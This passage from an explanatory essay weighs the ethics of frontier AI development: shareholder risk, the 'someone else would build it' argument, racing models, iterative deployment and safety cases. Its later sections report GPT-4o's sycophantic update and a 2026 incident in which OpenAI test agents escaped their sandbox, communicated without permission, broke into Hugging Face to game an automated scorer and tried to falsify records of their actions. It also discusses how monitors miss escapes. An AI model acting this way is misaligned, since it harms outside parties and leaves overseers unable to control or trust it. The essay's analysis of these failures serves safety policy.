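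Even honest, careful shareholders have a financial reason to accept more risk than the public should, because they can lose no more than they have invested. If a company worth $500 billion caused an accident that did $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss, while they would keep most of the profit if all went well.

None of this refutes Altman's argument. A philosopher with no shares could make the same case, and anyone can check the death rates and the arithmetic. Many of his critics have interests too. Pritzker was running for re-election. Proton, a Swiss privacy company, joked that Altman was happy to accept bad things "as long as they happen to you", and it sells a chatbot that competes with his.

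A speaker's interest in the outcome matters when people have to take his word. Suppose an executive would call his model safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. A listener who began with even odds that the model was safe should raise her estimate only to 54 percent when he calls it safe. If an independent inspector passed it instead, she should raise her estimate to 83 percent, assuming the inspector passes 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones. If the executive called the model unsafe, she should lower her estimate to 20 percent.

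By this reasoning, Altman's assurance that OpenAI has never taken a 10 percent risk deserves little weight until outsiders can check it, and his admission that nobody has solved alignment deserves much more. In The Contrarian's *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm*, Pritzker similarly says people should listen when developers give up fortunes to issue a warning. But warnings can also serve a company's interests by making its product sound powerful and protecting it from lawsuits. CBS News reports that almost a third of Anthropic's share filing dealt with risks.

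In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026), the columnist Kate Aronoff argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate them. She is right that a more trustworthy chief executive would not solve the problem. The pensioner who lost her savings would still need someone to repay her, and she would still have had no say.

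## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

A developer can admit that nobody gave it the right to take these risks and still argue that holding back would protect no one. Another company would build advanced AI instead, and the developer that held back out of concern for bystanders would have no influence over what happened to them. This is the replaceability argument for leaving the work to the companies now at the frontier.

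### A bet for companies and a race for countries

Anthropic makes the argument most openly. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct it wants from its models, calls the company's work "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less.

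Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why an organization concerned about safety would need to build large models itself. Some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Paying for access to somebody else's model would not be enough, because researchers have to look inside a model and retrain it.

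In the same essay, Anthropic writes that it must try hard to keep its safety research from hastening the arrival of dangerous technology, and that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries. Its argument for being at the frontier therefore never supported advancing it.

Politicians apply the argument to countries. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States leads China and he wants to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. His position reflects a serious moral claim,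 which Amodei also made in January, that if democracies stop, an authoritarian government may get superintelligence first, and people everywhere would be worse off.

### Glover's chemist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in such cases, but anyone who judges actions by their results will find it hard to refute.

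One common answer is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this fails, because the scientist can reply that the right question is what would happen if everyone took such a job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*, and that nothing would change then either.

Glover accepts that an act that truly has no effect on the outcome isn't wrong, but he looks for effects people overlook. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do something useful instead, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. His refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly and do little harm, he has to deceive his employers every day, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest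 of his life.

These effects are small for an obscure chemist with a large family and no other offers, and Glover allows that such a person might be justified in taking the job. But they are large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, Glover's example, whose refusal to go along with something would have made news. The head of a frontier developer is much more like Russell than the chemist. Thousands of engineers, investors and legislators watch what he does, and if he stopped over safety, they would ask whether he was right.

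Glover also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice changes what others choose. When some people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. AI development can spiral in the same way. OpenAI says others will build AI if it does not. Anthropic says the same, and Google might too, but each company helps make the claim true for the other two.

*Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes, describes another difficulty from the end of Glover's essay. Even if the excuse is sometimes sound, people who believe in it will use it to rationalize terrible behavior, so it might be better if few people knew about it. But the heads of AI companies repeat the excuse in essays and on podcasts.

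### Small contributions to a large danger

A developer may also say that it is one company among several and adds only a little to the total danger. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager notices the loss of a single bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which amounts to one lunch.

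He contrasts this with voting, where a sharp line separates winning from losing and an extra vote changes nothing unless it crosses that line. The danger from AI has features of both cases. If any one superintelligence could kill everyone, a second company that builds one adds nothing to the danger once the first company has built its own. But the time available for safety work shrinks gradually. If five companies together cut it by ten months, each has taken away about two months, even if no one could detect its share.

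Philosophers still disagree about cases where one person's restraint would achieve nothing. *The Difference We Make* (Forcehimes and Semrau, 2015) discusses carbon emissions, where people acting together could prevent serious harm but someone who acts alone only makes a sacrifice. The problem is less severe for frontier AI because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so each company's contribution is large enough to matter.

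### Two claims that conflict

Anthropic claims to make a difference by doing the work better than its replacement would. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, hears that if he turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, it will go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. Judged by results alone, George should take the job. Williams thought this ignored an important fact, that George would have to spend his days on work he finds abhorrent. That may be a good reason for an engineer to resign from an AI company. It helps less in deciding what the company should do, since George's refusal would not protect anyone from the rival's work.

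A developer that relies on George's reasoning can't also use the excuse Glover discusses, that its participation makes no difference. If it does the work better than its replacement would have, its choices matter, and it is responsible for them.

A rival's model is also an inexact replacement if it arrives later. Suppose a company six months ahead of its nearest rival trains a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Someone else would have trained such a model six months later, but hospitals and police would have had that time to prepare. That someone else would build it anyway is therefore a weaker excuse for the leading company than for the one in second place.

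Whether being more careful than the other developers justifies joining the race depends partly on how they respond. In a hypothetical race, two developers are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, and whichever wins would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company, whose risk would be 20 percent, is considering joining. If all three would then be equally likely to win and the others' risks stayed the same, its joining would lower the total risk from 50 percent to 40. But its arrival may frighten the other two into cutting corners, and if that raises each one's risk above 65 percent, the total risk would be higher than if the company had stayed out.

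Now suppose the company has joined and is considering going faster, which would raise its chance of winning from a third to a half. If the others don't react, this lowers the total risk only if the company's own risk stays below 30 percent. If the others react and their risk rises from 50 to 60 percent, going faster lowers the total risk only if it also makes the company safer than it was at the slower pace. So a good reason to take part may well not be a reason to speed up.

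### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

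A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make everyone less careful. A higher µ makes them more careful, because skill then matters more in the race and cutting corners gains less.

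The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1, the value at which dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in skill.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The most surprising result is that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, as a case with two teams shows. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.7, and both teams know this. Suppose also that their enmity is 0.5, so each values the other's success at half its own. The leader does best by setting its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives it a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety,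 or 0.5. To beat that, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the follower (half of the leader's 40 percent chance of success), so the follower gains nothing by cutting its safety to win.

If the leader chose a more careful safety level of 0.5, the follower could and would win with a level just under 0.3, so the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. If the lead doubled to 0.4, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.8, which would cut the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent. Knowing the size of the lead is therefore dangerous mainly when the lead is small.

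Real developers differ from these teams in many ways. They can improve their skills as they go, and good safety work can sometimes improve a product instead of delaying it. The model also has no careful entrant, since all the teams want the same things. But it shows how much added risk such an entrant would have to offset. With e = 1 and no information, a third team raises the risk from 50 percent to 67 percent. To bring it back to 50 percent, the newcomer would have to reduce everyone's enmity by a third, perhaps by building trust or sharing discoveries. A company that joins a race while describing its rivals as untrustworthy is likely to increase enmity instead.

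*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that people behave like this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

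The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind, though this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on these patterns, because the researchers found them after their original predictions had failed. The experiment also put only the players themselves at risk, whereas a reckless AI developer endangers everyone.

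### Did a careful company make the others more careful?

In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and they founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 a group that had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders founded Anthropic. Both companies were founded as the responsible alternative, and each became another fast, well-funded competitor.

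There is reasonable evidence that Anthropic raised standards, at least on paper. In *Core views on AI safety*, it promised to publish commitments to develop models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards, and it did so in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order suggests imitation, but governments were pressing all three companies for such policies at the time, so some version might have appeared anyway. Companies can also loosen written standards, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its own pledge to pause. More recently, Anews reports, Altman indicated after Amodei's September essay that OpenAI would follow similar safety practices. That is what the bet predicts, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has changed its practices.

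The best evidence that Anthropic sped up AI development concerns a product it did not release. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to release their own, ChatGPT. Its release set off a rush of investment across the industry. If their report is right, Anthropic kept Claude off the market but still helped start the race it had hoped to avoid, because OpenAI was reacting to it as a competitor. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed.

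In his notes, *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak finds the company's essay unpersuasive because it hardly mentions incentives. Founders, investors and employees all gain from going faster, he writes, and a company that expects to resist this pressure should explain how. He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Rivals have since copied some of its policies, which partly answers that question, but his worry about incentives remains.

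The net effect of Anthropic's founding is uncertain because nobody can observe a world without the company. It probably improved safety research and the industry's written standards, but it probably also intensified competition. Its founders could reasonably have expected in 2021 that the good would outweigh the harm. A company starting today would have a weaker argument because a frontier developer already makes safety its selling point, and another would add less.

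### Is the race inevitable?

All these arguments assume that powerful AI is coming regardless. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes this. She points out that people have held back many valuable technologies out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries often reached similar rules without a treaty. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who created gene-edited babies.

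But such restraint can lead to many deaths, as with the withdrawal of RotaShield, and advocates of speed would be right to cite the strep A ban too.

Grace also questions whether AI is an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build weapons, and a player who builds gives up one unit. If only one builds, it takes ten units from the other. Whatever the other does, each player is better off building, so both build and each loses one unit. Then she adds a chance, p, that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. A player who builds alone now gains 9 − 20p on average, which is positive only if p is below 45 percent. If the other player is building, a player is better off building too as long as p is below 90 percent.

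So for any risk between 45 and 90 percent, a player should build if the other builds and refrain if the other refrains. The players no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other. They mainly need to trust each other. Grace says her numbers are made up, and the 45 percent threshold depends heavily on them. If destruction means losing 100 units instead of ten, because extinction is much worse than defeat, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 8 percent. The 90 percent threshold stays the same.

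*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise rejects the idea that states are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If an American president says that the winner takes everything, Chinese officials who hear it have an obvious reason to want more computing power.

One reply to Grace is that cloning a person gives an army no advantage, whereas AI might. Another is that governments cheat on weapons agreements, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Her game also assumes that both players agree about p, the risk, but a government that thinks the risk is 2 percent will build even if its rival thinks it is 50 percent.

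Disagreement is especially dangerous when there are many developers, because the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could afford to train a frontier model, but the cost of training falls over time.

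These replies show that stopping AI everywhere and forever would be extremely hard, but Grace's argument requires less than that. If a few companies and two governments largely determine how quickly the frontier moves, then even if AI is coming regardless, the present schedule, which the case for speed depends on, may not be inevitable.

### China and the lead

The claim that whoever wins the AI race wins overall assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Grace (2023) points out in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but in this one the AI itself may be the winner. A country gains nothing by getting an uncontrollable system a year before its rival. A lead may also be short-lived. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

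Weapons can outlast the reason for building them. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* discusses Leo Szilard, the physicist who had the idea for the atomic bomb and pressed for the research that led to it because he feared Nazi Germany would build one first. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany had no serious bomb project, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Anyone who justifies building AI by pointing to China should be able to say what they would do if China fell far behind or agreed to stop.

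The worry about China is still reasonable. A government that already censors and watches its citizens could do both far more thoroughly with superintelligence, and its rivals would have good reason to fear it. But how much haste this justifies depends on how close the race is. In July 2026 Trump said that the United States was "substantially number one", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). If he is right, the United States has time to spend on safety, because in the racing model a large lead allows the leader to be careful.

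Public estimates of the lead are rough. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to 14 months. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, seven months of it would reduce a 10 percent risk to about 6.7 percent. If it removes only a tenth each year, the risk would fall to about 9.4 percent. The first reduction is well worth having but the second is slight, so the value of the lead depends on how much safety work would accomplish in that time.

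A single American company can't use the country's whole lead over China to pause, because its nearest rival is usually another American company, perhaps only two or three months behind. If it pauses for seven months, a domestic competitor will overtake it long before China catches up. A rule that applied to all American developers would let them use the whole lead, which gives a government worried about China a reason to regulate its companies together instead of leaving each to decide alone.

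The lead may also be easier to keep than it looks. Developers who are behind learn a lot from the leader's published work and from training on its models' answers, so when the leader slows down, they probably slow down somewhat too. Theft is the big exception, because someone who steals a model's weights catches up at once, no matter how fast the leader has been moving. Better security therefore both protects the lead and makes AI safer, so a country that fears losing the race has no reason to put off improving security.

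## Does early release make AI safer?

Early release, like security, could serve both speed and safety. AI developers say that releasing models early is a way of making AI safe. If they are right, early releases would help both the patients who are waiting and the bystanders who might get hurt, so a developer wouldn't have to choose between them.

OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public so that society and the developer learn from each.

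### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with 124 million parameters and ending with 1.5 billion. Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside institutions studied questions such as how easily machine-written text fools readers.

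Solaiman and colleagues found very little misuse of GPT-2. Some people on public forums discussed misusing it, mostly after the first press coverage, but they seemed to lack the skill to do much. The researchers admit that watching these forums would not reveal what a government or a sophisticated criminal group was doing. They concede that OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 secret for long. A student in Munich built a copy but decided not to publish it, and students at Brown University built and published another.

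OpenAI now regards its caution over GPT-2 as excessive. Its 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, and so treated weak models as practice for it. It now expects a long series of steps, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In April 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at the company, disagrees, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The 2019 report supports him, since it describes how OpenAI used findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones.

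If OpenAI's caution was a mistake, developers should release models sooner. If it was an early success for iterative deployment, they should release models in small steps and check carefully for problems after each one, as OpenAI did for nine months with a model far weaker than today's. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the caution was a mistake, because a precaution may be sensible even if the danger never appears.

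### How release could help

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in February 2023, makes the fullest case for iterative deployment. He argues that developers learn things from real use that they could not work out in advance, that people and institutions need experience of AI to adapt to it, and that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one.

The argument that real use exposes faults that testing misses is strong. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the fault. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model every day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times on the first day. But a developer can learn nearly as much from a much smaller release. If only one conversation in a hundred used the new model, the fault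 would still appear about ten times a day, which is enough for an alert developer to find it, and about 990 fewer conversations a day would go wrong.

The argument about adaptation is also sound, since legislators and teachers can't easily prepare for something they have never seen. But people adapt slowly. If a school needs two years to change how it examines students, and a much better model comes out every four months, six more models will have come out by the time the school has adjusted to the first. This is a reason to show people new models early and leave long gaps between them. Altman himself writes that society and technology need time to adapt to each other.

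Small steps help most if each model resembles the one before it. A developer can then correct mild failures in a weak system before similar failures become deadly in a strong one, and it faces fewer situations in which it has, in Altman's phrase, "one shot to get it right". But some failures may appear only in strong systems. Learning to supervise a model that can't deceive its testers, for example, teaches a developer little about supervising one that can. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive. Releases also can't make progress gradual when a developer makes several large advances in the laboratory between one release and the next, which could happen if AI starts to do most AI research.

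In 2023, Altman expected progress to become fast in the final stages, and wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison was fair at the time, because Altman had not explained how anyone would know when the balance had changed, but it is less fair now that OpenAI has held back at least one finished model and paused some training.

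### Would waiting make progress more sudden?

A developer could study weak models in private for many years before releasing a strong one. Altman gave OpenAI's main reason for not waiting in a footnote to the 2023 essay. He argued that waiting creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that would make later progress more sudden. Computer chips improve every year even if nobody trains AI on them, so whoever starts again after a pause can use everything that has accumulated, and the world gets one huge advance instead of several smaller ones. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI therefore thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon and have it improve slowly afterwards.

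Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold every year. A developer who always uses all of it makes each year's run four times as large as the last. If everyone stops for three years while the supply keeps growing, the next run can be 64 times as large as the last one before the pause.

But the supply of computing power grows so fast largely because AI developers pay for it. If it would grow by only 40 percent a year without their orders, the next training run after a three-year halt could be about 2.7 times as large as the last, a smaller increase than developers now make in a single year. Developers who keep adding to the supply can't also cite its size as a reason to hurry, whatever good OpenAI hopes to do by buying so much of it.

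They could reply that chips already in use are not an unused stock, which is true of training up to a point. But a company can switch the chips that run its chatbot to a new system as soon as the system is ready, so the more chips it owns, the more copies of a dangerous model it could suddenly run. OpenAI suggested a better remedy in the same essay, which is that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power used to train new models. If they also bought fewer chips, they could slow down without creating much of an overhang.

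Unused ideas are harder to deal with. During a halt, researchers would keep inventing better methods, and somebody could later apply them all at once. Nobody knows how large the jump in capability would be, because researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it in a large training run. The risk of such a jump is a good reason to prefer steady progress to a long halt followed by a rush, but it doesn't show that steady progress has to be fast.

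### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but can't yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He noted that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

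Early release helps people foresee the effects of AI, but it also makes AI harder to change because they come to rely on it. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. Applied to AI, his advice suggests four conditions under which a developer can safely learn by releasing a model:

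- Someone notices the harm soon.
- The harm is limited, so that people survive it and can respond.
- The developer can reverse the release, and the damage isn't permanent.
- The developer corrects the fault before it releases a more capable model.

Whether a developer can meet these conditions depends partly on how it releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened. The paper also says serious research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

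### GPT-4o and the flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible plans and agreeing with delusions. Telling people what they want to hear in this way is called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout.

A few days later, in "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy", the company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had probably weakened its other protections against flattery. Its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it promised to add one.

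Learning by release worked well here. Users noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version because the model ran on its own servers. But some of its expert testers had already warned before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and the company went ahead partly because users in a small trial liked it. The ratings that helped cause the problem had also come from real use. Users' approval can mislead a developer because people like flattery, much as users of Claude approved of conversations in which it took over their decisions.

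Other harms take longer to notice. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him over months of conversations, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch the model ahead of Google in May 2024. Seven more lawsuits that November also alleged that the launch was rushed. In a court filing the same month, OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death, and no court had by then decided whether it had rushed the testing. *The Washington Post* had reported in July 2024 that staff had only about a week for some of the tests. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

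Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so withdrawing it could not have helped him. If his parents are right about the cause, his case fails the conditions that OpenAI met with the update, because the harm built up over months in private conversations and was permanent. A developer may learn from such a death how to prevent others, but that does not make it acceptable to find the fault this way, especially if more testing could have revealed it.

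OpenAI also found that a model can be hard to withdraw once people depend on it. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who had become attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Giving Mythos to defenders first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview more cautiously in April 2026. The company said the model had found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It first gave the model to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These defenders could then repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

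This is a good use of early access because it gives an advantage to people who can reduce the danger. Anthropic could also cut off a user who abused the model. OpenAI had similarly suggested in 2025 that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release an AI's output and keep the AI itself private. Releasing a software fix, for example, protects people who have never used the model that found the flaw.

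But an early warning helps only if people act on it. When Anthropic announced the model, it said more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Even once a fix exists, a hospital with old equipment may take years to install it. Anthropic also chose which defenders got early access, and it left out most of the world's small banks and hospitals. Defenders lose their advantage once attackers get a comparable model, perhaps from another developer or through a leak.

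The Mythos release doesn't show that building such models sooner makes people safer. If rivals are six months behind, defenders get a head start of about six months whether Anthropic finishes the model in 2026 or 2028. By 2028, defenders might also have better ways to repair software. The strongest reason to build it in 2026 would be evidence that a less careful developer was about to build one anyway.

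### An accident before release

A model can do serious damage before its release, while iterative deployment concerns what developers learn afterward. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on difficult cybersecurity problems. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally led the attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released.

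OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated program scored their answers so that they could trick it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs.

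OpenAI took about a week to find out what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It had also missed an earlier opportunity to stop them. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that the agents were communicating in an unexpected way, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test.

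Releasing the prototype earlier could not have prevented this, because a developer has to train and test a model before anyone else can use it. A faster schedule would have left less time to secure the tests. Hugging Face also did not choose to take part in the experiment, unlike a customer who tries a new chatbot.

Forlini reports that the models were running without the kind of safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products. A model kept inside a company can therefore still be unsafe, and preparing it for release may force the developer to protect it better. That is a fair argument for early release, but the sensible response is to protect internal models too. OpenAI learned a great deal from the accident, but it was lucky that the harm wasn't worse. If the agents had damaged a hospital's systems, people might have died.

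### Safety cases before training

Altman acknowledged the gap two months later. In posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he said that developers' earlier safety policies had dealt mainly with releasing finished models, not with what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds at a task.

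A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers have long used safety cases in dangerous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. For a training run, the developer might argue that the model can't escape from its sandbox, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that its training gives it little reason to try. The developer would need evidence for each claim.

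OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines that advise developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records that agents can't alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

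Writing all this down is useful mainly because it makes a developer look for the weak points in its plan before the run begins. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, before the Hugging Face attack, the company did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. A reviewer who had asked how the company would know if agents had escaped might have noticed this.

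A safety case can also set rules in advance for stopping a run, but their details matter. Under the September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody confirmed a serious alert in time. That would not have helped in June, because staff responded to the alert and chose to continue. In August, OpenAI had described a stricter rule, under which staff should pause the activity when a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule might have stopped the agents in June if the monitor had rated the alert as serious enough.

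It is much harder to show that several protections will work together. Suppose that a model escapes from its sandbox in one training run out of 100, and that monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, an escape goes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000, and the chance of at least one unnoticed escape in 50 runs is about 5 percent. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If monitors miss half of the escapes, that chance rises to about 22 percent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to falsify records of their own actions, so developers can't assume that the failures are unrelated.

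OpenAI has responded by testing its protections together. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If those models can't get out, the result is useful evidence about them but weaker evidence about the more capable model the company is about to train. A safety case for training has to predict the behavior of a system that doesn't exist yet, so, like iterative deployment, it assumes that the next model will be enough like the last.

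Anthropic wrote in 2024 that probably nobody could give a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. No developer can yet set such a limit reliably. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because models show unexpected complexity at each new level of capability. The people who can veto a run also work for the company that wants the new model. Outside reviewers would make a safety case more credible, but their evidence would have the same gaps.

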